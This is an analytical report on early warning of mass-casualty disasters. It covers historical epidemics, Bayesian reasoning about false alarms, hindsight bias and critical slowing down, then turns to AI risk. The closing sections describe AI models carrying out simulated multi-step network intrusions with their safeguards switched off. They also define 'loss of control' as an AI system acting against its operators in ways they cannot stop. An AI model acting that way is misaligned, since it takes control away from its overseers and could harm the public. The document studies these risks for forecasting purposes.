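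The lead times in the table therefore mostly measure how long the obstacle held. A distant observer could have learned from the signals that an existing disease might arrive, but no one could have learned from them that a new one was about to emerge. If a new mechanism meets no obstacle, distant places get almost as little warning as the source.

Where an obstacle does exist, it may be worth watching as closely as the disease. Gamgee could not know when rinderpest would reach Britain, but he identified the route, and the first recorded case came less than four weeks after the first ship used it. The equivalent event in southern Africa came in February 1896, when the missionaries' cattle arrived from the Zambezi. A guard on the river crossings could have stopped the herd, or at least reported it before buyers dispersed the animals from Bulawayo.

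## False alarms, missing signals and hindsight

Plague, potato blight and rinderpest are famous because disaster followed the first outbreaks, so they are poor evidence of how well an early outbreak predicts a disaster. Searching backwards from a catastrophe will usually turn up some smaller event before it, but not the similar events that led to nothing. Geneticists sequenced teeth from Issyk-Kul because they were looking for the origin of the Black Death, and they confirmed the connection almost seven centuries after the outbreak there. If plague had killed a community in another valley and then died out, nobody would have had the same reason to test the remains.

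A fair test needs cases of four kinds.

| | Disaster followed | No disaster followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early signal | Black Death; Irish famine; rinderpest in southern Africa; influenza in autumn 1918 | Rinderpest in Egypt, as seen from south of the Sahara; swine influenza at Fort Dix, 1976 |
| No signal the victims could have read | Smallpox in the Caribbean and Mexico, 1518–20 | Nearly all ordinary years |

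### Outbreaks that stayed where they were

Rinderpest entered Egypt several times before 1887, according to Anipedia, but any infection that persisted there stayed isolated from the rest of Africa's cattle. Flock and Herd, a website on livestock disease, reports that an introduction in 1841 killed about 665,000 cattle and that replacement animals brought the disease back in 1843, killing another 350,000. For cattle owners farther south, these outbreaks would have been false alarms, since rinderpest did not reach the Cape Colony until 1896, 55 years after the 1841 introduction.

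Some signals without a disaster are successes rather than false alarms. During both world wars, rinderpest moved south through Tanzania towards the gap between Lakes Tanganyika and Malawi. Veterinary services restricted cattle movements, vaccinated all the stock in the gap and, to varying degrees, cleared cattle and susceptible wildlife from a strip 6 to 40 kilometres wide. The disease went no farther. In 1983 and 1984, three governments vaccinated stock in the same belt against a new epidemic, but the virus never got past Tanzania's central railway line, so nobody knows whether the vaccinated belt would have stopped it. A simple count would list all three episodes as false alarms, although people probably prevented a disaster in each of the first two.

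Potatoes had also failed in Ireland many times before the blight. Cecil Woodham-Smith's *The Great Hunger* (1962) cites the 1851 Irish census commissioners' count of 24 crop failures since 1728, or about one every five years. Frost caused some, and the diseases curl and dry rot caused others. The frost of 1739–40 led to a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, but most failures caused hunger on a much smaller scale.

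None of these failures was a precursor of the blight, because the blight had a different cause. An official who read in September 1845 that potatoes were rotting could not be sure of that, and the number of earlier false alarms he counted depended on what he thought was causing the rot. If he blamed the weather, as Lindley did, he had two dozen earlier cases to compare, most of which had passed without a catastrophe. If he blamed a new fungus, as Berkeley did, he had no earlier Irish cases.

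### Fort Dix, 1976

The best-documented false alarm began in January 1976 at Fort Dix, an army training centre. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 serious cases of swine influenza among the soldiers, one of them fatal. It estimates from blood tests that the virus infected about 230 recruits, or about 142 counting only cases confirmed by isolating the virus. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, few people under 50 had antibodies to it, and it was spreading from person to person. The outbreak was therefore a plausible sign of a mechanism shift, but the virus had disappeared from the camp by the end of February, and nobody ever isolated it outside.

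The National Academy of Sciences' *The Swine Flu Affair*, which Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote for the US health secretary in 1978, reconstructs how officials responded to this signal. On 10 March, an advisory committee met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a number aloud. On 13 March, the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza. On 15 March, with the evidence unchanged since the meeting, David Mathews, then health secretary, told the budget director that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976".

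Sencer recalled one committee member, Reuel Stallones, arguing that "always before when a new strain was found there was a subsequent pandemic". This was selection on the outcome, because researchers had identified the earlier strains as a result of the pandemics they caused. A new virus that infected a few hundred people in 1930 and then vanished would probably have passed for ordinary influenza, so the record could hardly contain a false alarm.

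In 1976 the US government decided to vaccinate everyone against swine flu. Between 1 October and 16 December more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), a defence of the campaign by two of the officials who ran it, gives 45 million. The pandemic never came, but doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary paralysis, among vaccinated people. The CDC's surveillance data suggested that vaccinated people had about a 1 in 105,000 risk of the syndrome, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and about a 1 in 2 million risk of dying from it. For 40 to 45 million people, this implies roughly 380 to 430 cases and about 20 deaths. Time reported nearly 400 cases in early 1977.

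The World Health Organization had the same evidence and recommended waiting, though not necessarily because it interpreted it better. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes the policy to member states' limited capacity to produce vaccine. Countries that could not make enough vaccine had little to gain from deciding they needed it.

### Smallpox in the Caribbean and Mexico, 1518–20

The opposite of a false alarm is a disaster that arrives without warning. Smallpox broke out on Hispaniola in December 1518, and within weeks the friars governing the island reported that it had killed about a third of the native Taíno. Historians know of no earlier outbreak in the Americas that could have served as a warning. Spaniards had been sailing to the island for 26 years, but most adults on board had caught smallpox as children and were immune, and the voyage usually lasted longer than any infection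 among the rest. The Atlantic was a barrier, like the Sahara, and each safe crossing would have made it look more reliable.

Historians can calculate a lead time for the smallpox epidemic in Mexico because there was an earlier signal. The disease appeared on Hispaniola about 16 months before a Spanish expedition from Cuba brought it to the Gulf coast in the spring of 1520. It reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, that autumn and killed the ruler, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking power. The friar Motolinía, who arrived in 1524, wrote that more than half the people died in most provinces. Nobody counted the dead, and modern estimates vary widely.

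The Aztecs had no usable lead time, because they could have heard about the Caribbean outbreak only from Spaniards. Educated people in Seville knew what smallpox was, and after January 1519 they could have learned how deadly it was to people never exposed to it. Only they could have recognized the warning, and they were in little danger from the disease.

### The mild spring of 1918

The first wave of the 1918 influenza was a clear signal, but it misled people about the pandemic's severity. It spread through Europe, India and the Americas in the spring and summer, making many people ill but killing few. According to *Associations between rurality and regional differences in sociodemographic factors*, deaths in Missouri exceeded the normal level by about 2 per 10,000 people in the spring wave, compared with 12.7 in October alone and 12.3 in December. The pandemic killed tens of millions worldwide,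 most of them in the autumn wave.

The ages of the dead were a better clue to the 1918 influenza pandemic than their number. In *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923*, Hoffman (2011) found in the city's death certificates that deaths from influenza and pneumonia shifted towards young adults in February 1918, about eight months before the October peak. This shift is typical when a pandemic strain appears. Hoffman knew to look for it, but a doctor in Saint Joseph at the time would have seen only a handful of unexpected deaths in one winter.

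The first good evidence of severity came from the US Army in France. *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War* quotes the diary of Colonel Jefferson Kean, a senior army surgeon, who noted on 9 August that the disease "becomes more virulent" and on 17 August that it was becoming more fatal. The army's worst week came in October, about nine weeks after the first entry, with 1,451 deaths. Signs that influenza was coming had appeared months ahead, but there were only weeks of warning that it would be deadly.

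The spring wave may have protected some of the people it infected against the autumn wave. *Spatial dynamics of the 1918 influenza pandemic* describes growing evidence that it gave populations some immunity, while *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* finds the reports conflicting. If it did protect them, places that escaped the spring wave would have been more vulnerable in the autumn.

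Officials in 1976 knew this history. Sencer and Millar point out that after the first outbreak in 1918, the disease did not become widespread until late summer. A quiet spring after Fort Dix therefore reassured officials less than it otherwise would have.

### How likely a disaster is once a signal appears

Bayes' rule combines three numbers. The base rate, *B*, is the chance of a disaster in a given period before any signal appears. The detection rate, *h*, is the share of disasters that a signal precedes. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of disaster-free periods in which the same kind of signal appears anyway. The chance of disaster once a signal has appeared is then:

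P(disaster given signal) = *hB* / [*hB* + *f*(1 − *B*)]

Suppose a region has a 2% chance of a mortality break in any decade, a signal precedes 75% of breaks, and a similar signal appears in 10% of decades without one. In 1,000 such decades, there would be 20 breaks, 15 of them preceded by a signal, and 98 signals in the 980 decades without a break. A break would therefore follow 15 of the 113 signals, or 13%.

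The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Chance of disaster after a signal | Chance of disaster without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (*B* = 2%, *h* = 75%, *f* = 10%) | 13% | 0.6% |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 17% | 0 |
| False-alarm rate halved to 5% | 23% | 0.5% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 1% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Base rate doubled to 4% | 24% | 1.1% |
| Base rate cut to 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.06% |

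In the first row, a disaster is more than six times as likely after a signal as before it, yet 87% of signals are false alarms. Someone who ignores every signal will usually be right but will miss three-quarters of the disasters.

Lowering the false-alarm rate, *f*, helps most. The odds of disaster after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by *h*/*f*, where *h* is the detection rate. Since *h* cannot exceed 100%, perfect detection would raise the odds by only a third in this example, whereas cutting *f* to a tenth would multiply them by ten. Stallones's 1976 argument in effect set *f* at zero, which makes a pandemic certain whatever the other numbers are. The detection rate matters more to someone who has seen no signal and wants to know how reassuring that is. The base rate matters as much as *f* in the formula, but nobody can improve it, and after a mechanism shift estimates of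 it may be wrong by a factor of ten.

An observer can often lower *f* by being stricter about what counts as a signal. In 1974 and 1975 American doctors documented two people who had caught swine influenza after close contact with pigs. They found no spread beyond family members who also had contact with pigs. Treating each case as a signal would have raised an alarm in both years. Requiring person-to-person spread would have left only the Fort Dix alarm, and requiring a second outbreak elsewhere would have left none. But each stricter rule shortens the lead time, as the higher threshold did on the Nebraska creek. Statistical indicators of an approaching threshold involve the same trade-off.

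Time passing without new cases is also evidence. In July 1976 President Gerald Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, answered that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was true, but it gave Ford no reason to reconsider. Suppose the chance of a pandemic had been 10% in March, and a true pandemic virus had an 80% chance of causing new cases somewhere by July. Finding none would then have cut the chance of a pandemic to about 2%. If officials, because of 1918, thought such a virus had only a 40% chance of causing new cases by July, the chance of a pandemic would still have been about 6%. Officials disagreed about how long a dangerous virus could stay hidden, and they could have argued about that directly if they had been willing to use numbers.

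### When acting on a weak signal still pays

Acting on a warning is justified when the probability of disaster exceeds the loss that acting would cause divided by the loss that it would prevent.

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that a swine influenza epidemic could cost the United States more than $6 billion without prevention, and that buying and giving the vaccine to the whole population would cost about $213 million, or $1 per person. If vaccination prevented half of the loss, it would pay for itself as long as the probability of an epidemic was above about 7%. The committee members' private guesses ran from 2% to 20%, so whether the campaign made economic sense depended on which of them was right. The paper's fuller analysis assumed a 10% chance and found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit. A campaign limited to adults of 25 and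 over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted. About a fifth of the whole population was eventually vaccinated.

These sums leave out the damage to later warnings. The New York Times printed an article headed "Swine Flu Fiasco", the new health secretary replaced Sencer, and when the government asked for money for influenza vaccine in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee mocked the request as coming "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". Sencer and Millar still think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That is reasonable for a single decision, but if each false alarm makes the next response smaller, it does harm beyond the money spent on it.

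Officials could have limited the harm from the false alarm by deciding separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it. Manufacturers had to start production in March because of their egg supplies, but nobody had to be vaccinated before the autumn. Russell Alexander, another committee member, asked what evidence should make the government stop preparing to immunise people and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. CDC staff objected to stockpiling because immunity took two weeks to develop, and in that time influenza could cross a city, or the country by air. Kilbourne, the virologist who in February had publicly predicted a pandemic, defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Neustadt and Fineberg think that an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size, would have served the country well even if the virus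 had returned. Some sceptical state officials told them that their states could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months.

The threshold is lowest for actions that people can reverse. Peel's government could have sold its £100,000 of maize if the potatoes had recovered, and would have lost only the storage costs and any fall in price. Slaughtering healthy cattle, as Soga's remedy could require, cannot be reversed, so it needs a stronger signal.

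### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

To use Bayes' rule, someone must already have picked out the signal, which is hard. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter calls evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory information around it noise. She argues that the Americans had relevant material before Japan attacked their fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, but failed to foresee the attack because they had too much irrelevant material.

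Her best example is a message from September 1941, in which Tokyo divided Pearl Harbor into five areas and asked its consulate in Honolulu which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had deciphered it by October. It now looks like a plan for bombing, but Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships at other ports, and officers in Washington had other explanations, such as a wish to keep messages short. Most of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, and Japan did attack there. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, radar operators in Hawaii detected the approaching planes about fifty minutes before the first bombs fell. The officer they telephoned assumed they were American bombers due from California.

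The American reports on potato rot were noisy in the same way, because nothing marked Teschemacher's explanation as better than its rivals.

The historian David Kahn later rejected Wohlstetter's explanation, arguing that no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he is right, better sorting of the evidence would not have helped, and the Americans needed spies or patrols that could produce a signal. The Honolulu message partly supports both views, because it concerned the right harbour but did not mention an attack.

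### What people misremember after a disaster

Wohlstetter observed that a signal becomes clear after the event, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those who had read that the British won put it at more than one in two, even though Fischhoff had told them to judge from the rest of the account. Fischhoff and Beyth found a similar effect in people's memories. Before President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various results were. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the results they believed had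 happened.

The experiment closest to the cases here involved a warning about a flood. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said yes. Another group read the same evidence, learned that the city had declined to pay and a flood had followed, and judged whether the city had been negligent. More than half said it had. Warning the second group about hindsight bias made almost no difference.

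Guilbault and colleagues (2004) reviewed 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a moderate average effect, about four-tenths of a standard deviation. That is enough to distort a judgement, but it does not mean that every neglected warning only looks like one in hindsight. Asking people to list reasons why events might have turned out otherwise reduces the bias more reliably than telling them to ignore the outcome.

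An official in 1893 could have defended the Cape government's inaction by pointing out that nobody had confirmed the diagnosis, that a wide river lay in the way, and that rinderpest had repeatedly struck Egypt without reaching the south. These were fair reasons not to slaughter cattle that year but much weaker reasons not to prepare, because a compensation plan, an agreement with neighbouring governments and a watch on the Zambezi crossings would have cost little if the disease had never come.

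## Statistical warning signs before a threshold is crossed

A place's own records might contain a warning if their ordinary ups and downs changed in a recognisable way before a disaster. The main theory behind this idea is *critical slowing down*, in which some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. Past the threshold, they move to a different state instead of returning to their usual one, as an overfished stock does when it collapses.

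### Why recovery slows down

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, illustrate this with a single quantity *x* that changes at the rate

dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b)

where *c* is positive and *b* is larger than *a*. At *x* = *a* nothing changes. If *x* is a little above *a*, the rate is negative and *x* falls back, and if it is a little below, the rate is positive and *x* rises again. So *a* is the resting level. Above *b* the rate is positive and *x* runs away, so *b* is the point of no return.

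If a small disturbance *e* pushes *x* to *a* + *e*, *x* then changes at the rate c·e·(e − (b − a)), which is almost exactly −c(b − a)·e when *e* is tiny. The disturbance therefore dies away at the rate *k* = c(b − a). If outside conditions slowly push *a* and *b* together, *k* falls towards zero, and at the threshold the system does not recover at all.

Nobody can prod a climate to see how fast it recovers, but weather and accidents disturb most systems all the time. If an observer measures the deviation *y* from the resting level at regular intervals Δt, each value is what remains of the last one plus a new random shock of typical size σ:

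y(next) = α·y(now) + shock, with α = e^(−kΔt)

Here α is the *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. The variance, or average squared deviation, is σ²/(1 − α²). As *k* approaches zero, α approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. The table uses *c* = 1, Δt = 1 and shocks of the same small size in every row.

| Distance to the threshold (b − a) | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance, in multiples of σ² |
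|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |

Variance gives a late warning because it rises by only about a third over the first half of the distance to the threshold, and most of the increase comes when the system is almost there. By then a shock of ordinary size may push the system over, so a rising trend is poor evidence of when the system will cross.

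Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population and found the same pattern. When they raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, close to the point of collapse, the standard deviation of the population rose almost sixfold and its autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90. They also cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, which found that autocorrelation rose before each one.

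### Chains of infection below the threshold

For an infectious disease, the threshold is a reproduction number *R* of 1. Below it, each imported case starts a chain that eventually dies out. The first person infects *R* others on average, they infect *R*² between them, and so on, which gives a mean outbreak size of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At *R* = 0.5, an imported case leads to an average outbreak of 2 cases, including the imported one. At *R* = 0.9 the average is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. A disease can therefore come much closer to causing an epidemic while every outbreak still ends by itself, and the visible sign would be larger clusters.

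A few clusters are not enough to detect this, though. In the simplest model, in which people infect others at a constant rate until they recover, more than half of imported cases infect nobody even at *R* = 0.9. The average cluster size is 10 because a minority of chains are long. A health office could easily go years without seeing a long chain, or could see one in the first month by chance.

*Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) extends this model with a small, steady flow of cases from outside the population. A chance surge in cases then dies away at a rate proportional to 1 − *R*, which corresponds to *k*. If an infection lasts a week on average, a surge takes 1.4 weeks to halve at *R* = 0.5 and 6.9 weeks at *R* = 0.9.

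To test whether statistical indicators could warn of an approaching epidemic threshold, researchers simulated a population of 1,000 in which *R* rose steadily from 0 to 2 over 10 to 40 years, and calculated eight indicators from the weekly number of infected people. Variance and autocorrelation generally rose before *R* reached 1. But a variance of 40 was compatible with any *R* from about 0.8 to 1.1, so it showed that the threshold was near but not whether the disease had crossed it. When *R* took ten years to reach 2, it rose by 0.38 over the 100 weeks used to calculate each indicator, so the indicators lagged behind the current risk. A shorter window reduces this lag but makes the indicators noisier.

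Brett and colleagues also note that better reporting raises the number of recorded cases but not the autocorrelation, so a rise in both is stronger evidence that a disease is spreading more easily than a rise in cases alone. Checking both would help with records like the American potato reports, but those give only three yearly totals, far too few to calculate an autocorrelation.

These were very simple models. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* tested five models of a measles-like disease, the most complex of which simulates individual people. In each, vaccination fell from 92% to 70% over 15 years. The paper also found evidence of slowing down before the disease returned.

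### Tests on real outbreaks

In 2022 Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues wrote in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* that studies documenting the effect in real diseases were still scarce. One of the most thorough is Brett and Rohani's *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* (2020). They trained an algorithm on 10,000 simulated epidemics, half of them with *R* rising to 1, to combine eight indicators into one score. They then applied it to case records not used in training.

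The best result was for mumps in England, which broke out across the country in 2004–05. The national score crossed the alarm level around 2000, about four years before the outbreak. At the local level, the algorithm flagged an average of 4.6 of 157 local authorities each week before 2000, and 23 at the start of 2004. It gave a fairly large number of false alarms in the years between. Raising the alarm level removed most of them but shortened the lead time, as on the Nebraska creek.

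Whooping cough in the United States was a harder test because it came back in some states and not others. From 1990 the algorithm flagged nearly all of the 37 states (counting Washington, DC) where the disease was returning, but also 30% to 50% of the 12 where it was not. A flag modestly raised the chance that a state was one of the 37, from 76% to roughly 86–91%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. In Wyoming, for instance, the disease may have returned too late for the test to count it.

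The algorithm warned of Madagascar's 2017 plague outbreak about 30 days before the main outbreak but 27 days after the first reported case, so it was forecasting that a known outbreak would grow. In Puerto Rico, it gave 18 months' warning of a 2006 outbreak of one type of dengue, but it could not predict the return of another type in 2007 because there had been no cases to analyse.

COVID-19 supplied many more records. *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) covers ten countries and regions that had a second wave in mid-2020. The theory's conditions roughly held in six, where *R* rose slowly, the random fluctuations were close to a bell curve, or both. The team scored each indicator on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In those six, variance scored 0.67 or 0.71, depending on how the team removed the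 underlying trend, and autocorrelation scored about 0.52. In the four where the conditions did not hold, variance scored 0.20 or 0.09, because it tended to fall when it should have risen.

The longest lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which was running more than 70,000 tests a week on a population of about 600,000. Even five days may be an overestimate, since the team dated the start of each second wave to the day when its estimate made it practically certain that *R* was above 1. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days for the early response alone.

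Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, got a worse result when they calculated ten indicators for each of 27 European countries around the start of its second wave. In total, there were 61 significant falls and 22 significant rises, although the theory predicts that nearly all the indicators should rise.

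Variance and autocorrelation can fail to warn of a second epidemic wave if the first is still receding when *R*, the average number of people each case infects, begins to climb again. In simulations where *R* stayed at 0.5 for 200 days between the waves, both indicators rose before the second wave. When it stayed there for only 50 days, they first fell, because the tail of the first wave was larger than the small fluctuations that carry the signal. The theory behind these indicators applies only if conditions change slowly compared with the time the system takes to settle.

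The two studies disagree even about Luxembourg. Proverbio and colleagues found that variance rose clearly there before the second wave, while Dablander and colleagues found that four indicators fell and one rose. One team analysed the number of people currently infected and the other the number of new cases, and they covered different periods. Both choices are defensible, and an official in June 2020 would not have known which analysis to trust.

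Later work has not settled the matter. *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* finds that the signals were more reliable in some waves than in others. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025) are more hopeful. In *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, they extend the method to the peaks and troughs of a wave and see increasing evidence that it can help modellers prepare for rises and falls in cases.

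### Collapses that happen by chance

Researchers chose the eight ancient climate changes because a sudden change had occurred, so these cases support the theory less strongly than they seem to. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested the effect of this kind of selection in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. The prosecutor's fallacy is the courtroom mistake of treating the small chance that an innocent person would match a description as the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

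Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept its birth and death rates fixed, so nothing was pushing it towards that threshold. It still collapsed in 266 runs, through an unlucky series of deaths. (Their article gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, so the share that collapsed is uncertain.) Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to show a rising trend in the stretch before each collapse than in the runs as a whole. An unlucky series of deaths moves the population steadily away from its usual size, so neighbouring values resemble each other and the spread widens, as they would if changing conditions were pushing the population towards the threshold.

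A more demanding method fits an equation for the approach to a threshold instead of looking for any rise. It gave no false alarms in the 266 collapses, though Boettiger and Hastings do not think it is immune to them. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large swing can produce the same false signs, even if the system then recovers.

The theory also has gaps that are not due to mistakes. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) review systems that shift suddenly without slowing down and others that slow down without shifting. They warn that a pattern that means danger in one system can mean the opposite in another. An observer therefore has to know roughly what kind of system it is before interpreting the statistics, and this is the knowledge they are most likely to lack after a mechanism shift.

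### Shocks from outside

Scheffer and colleagues say these indicators cannot detect sudden outside change. Brett and Rohani say the same of an animal virus that spreads easily between people from the start, and of influenza strains that arise when two viruses exchange genes. Plague in Europe, blight in Ireland, rinderpest south of the Zambezi and smallpox in Mexico were all shocks of this kind, in which a new disease reached a population where it could spread at once. The Cape Colony had no rinderpest cases before 1896, and so no chains of transmission that could have grown longer. Even perfect records of its healthy herds would have given no warning.

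The source of the plague is a possible exception. If the bacterium passed from marmots to people near Issyk-Kul several times before 1338, the early chains of infection may have grown longer as conditions changed. The gravestones would be unlikely to show this because most graves had no stone. A chain of ten deaths would have left about two gravestones, too few to stand out from the ordinary variation between years.

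Ireland's exposure to crop failure also built up over decades, whereas the blight arrived suddenly. If the poor were coming closer to a point where one lost harvest meant mass death, deaths might have taken longer to return to normal after each successive crop failure before the famine. Testing this would require yearly death counts covering each failure. Even a clear trend would have been a warning only of Ireland's growing fragility, not of a new disease.

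Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws the same distinction for AI. It contrasts the usual picture of a single decisive catastrophe with smaller harms that accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. A decisive event would resemble rinderpest crossing the river, and slowing down need not precede it. Whether slowing down would precede a gradual accumulation is an open question. Finding out would require measuring, over years, how quickly a society or an institution recovers from small AI-related shocks. If AI systems changed faster than the institutions recovered, the indicators could fall as the danger grew, as they did in Europe in 2020.

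## Which measurements could give advance notice of mass-casualty harm from AI

The warnings in the historical cases were more direct than a gradual change in recovery times. People saw the effects of a new disease in one place while an obstacle delayed its arrival in another, where people depended on what the disease would destroy. Each of these conditions has a rough counterpart in AI.

| In the historical cases | Counterpart in AI | What researchers measure |
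|---|---|---|
| A new disease strikes in one place (Issyk-Kul, Philadelphia, Eritrea) | A dangerous ability appears in a model that few people can use | Simulated cyberattacks, laboratory trials, developers' danger thresholds |
| An obstacle holds it up (the Sahara, the Atlantic, the Zambezi) | Other people cannot yet run a model with that ability | How far published models trail the best ones |
| The disease spreads at a certain speed | Abilities grow at a certain speed | The length of the tasks that models can complete |
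| People depend on potatoes or cattle | People depend on a few AI models and on connected infrastructure | Very little |

AI could cause mass deaths in two main ways. Attackers could use a model to make a weapon or disable services that keep people alive. An AI system could also act against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop, which researchers call loss of control. The same measurement can give months of notice of an attack but none of a loss of control, because attackers must first get a capable model, while loss of control can happen when only the developer has it.

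### Dangerous abilities in models that few people can use

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether the most capable AI models can break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded twice as often. That version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An attack of this kind is closer to a threat to life, because such systems run power stations and waterworks.

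AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no route into it. The models, made by OpenAI, had no login and were told only to take over the research systems' administrator account. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, never succeeded. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

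The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection, and no human defenders watched the network. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, but said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor" because larger budgets, better tools or a human helper could improve the models' results.

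Zero Energy's main weakness for early warning is that scores went from no successes to nothing but successes within a few months. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A range gives no notice while every model fails it, and it cannot measure further progress once every new model solves it. The average number of steps completed is more useful because it can rise before any model finishes. In April, for example, two models had got partway through The Last Ones, so a reader could guess that others would soon finish it.

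Benchmarks with graded difficulty can also give an earlier signal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's models on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled Easy, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. A first success at the Elite level could therefore still give notice, but it is hard to estimate when that will happen because the labels do not track how difficult the challenges are for AI. Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

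Developers also set danger thresholds for their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, has two. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, almost seven months later.

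Anyone who had treated High as a warning of Critical would have had those seven months to prepare. But this is a single case, and OpenAI was judging its own models. Because OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, the earlier model may have been below the threshold, which would make the true interval shorter. The framework has no level above Critical, so it can give no further warning in cybersecurity.

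Biology probably matters more than cyberattacks for mass casualties, because a disease can spread and a network intrusion usually kills nobody. The most direct test is to compare people who have an AI model with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

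The trial found no measurable benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out a large one. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people would have finished, compared with five in the internet group, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The participants also worked in the summer of 2025, using the models available then. Trials like this take months to run and publish, so better models have usually replaced the tested ones by the time the results appear.

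In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for a new model without waiting for such evidence, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. If the trial is right about the models of that summer, the warning came before models had this ability. Whether it was an early warning or a false alarm depends on whether later models gain the ability. The burden was small either way, because Anthropic could have loosened the protections later.

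### The delay before anyone can run such a model

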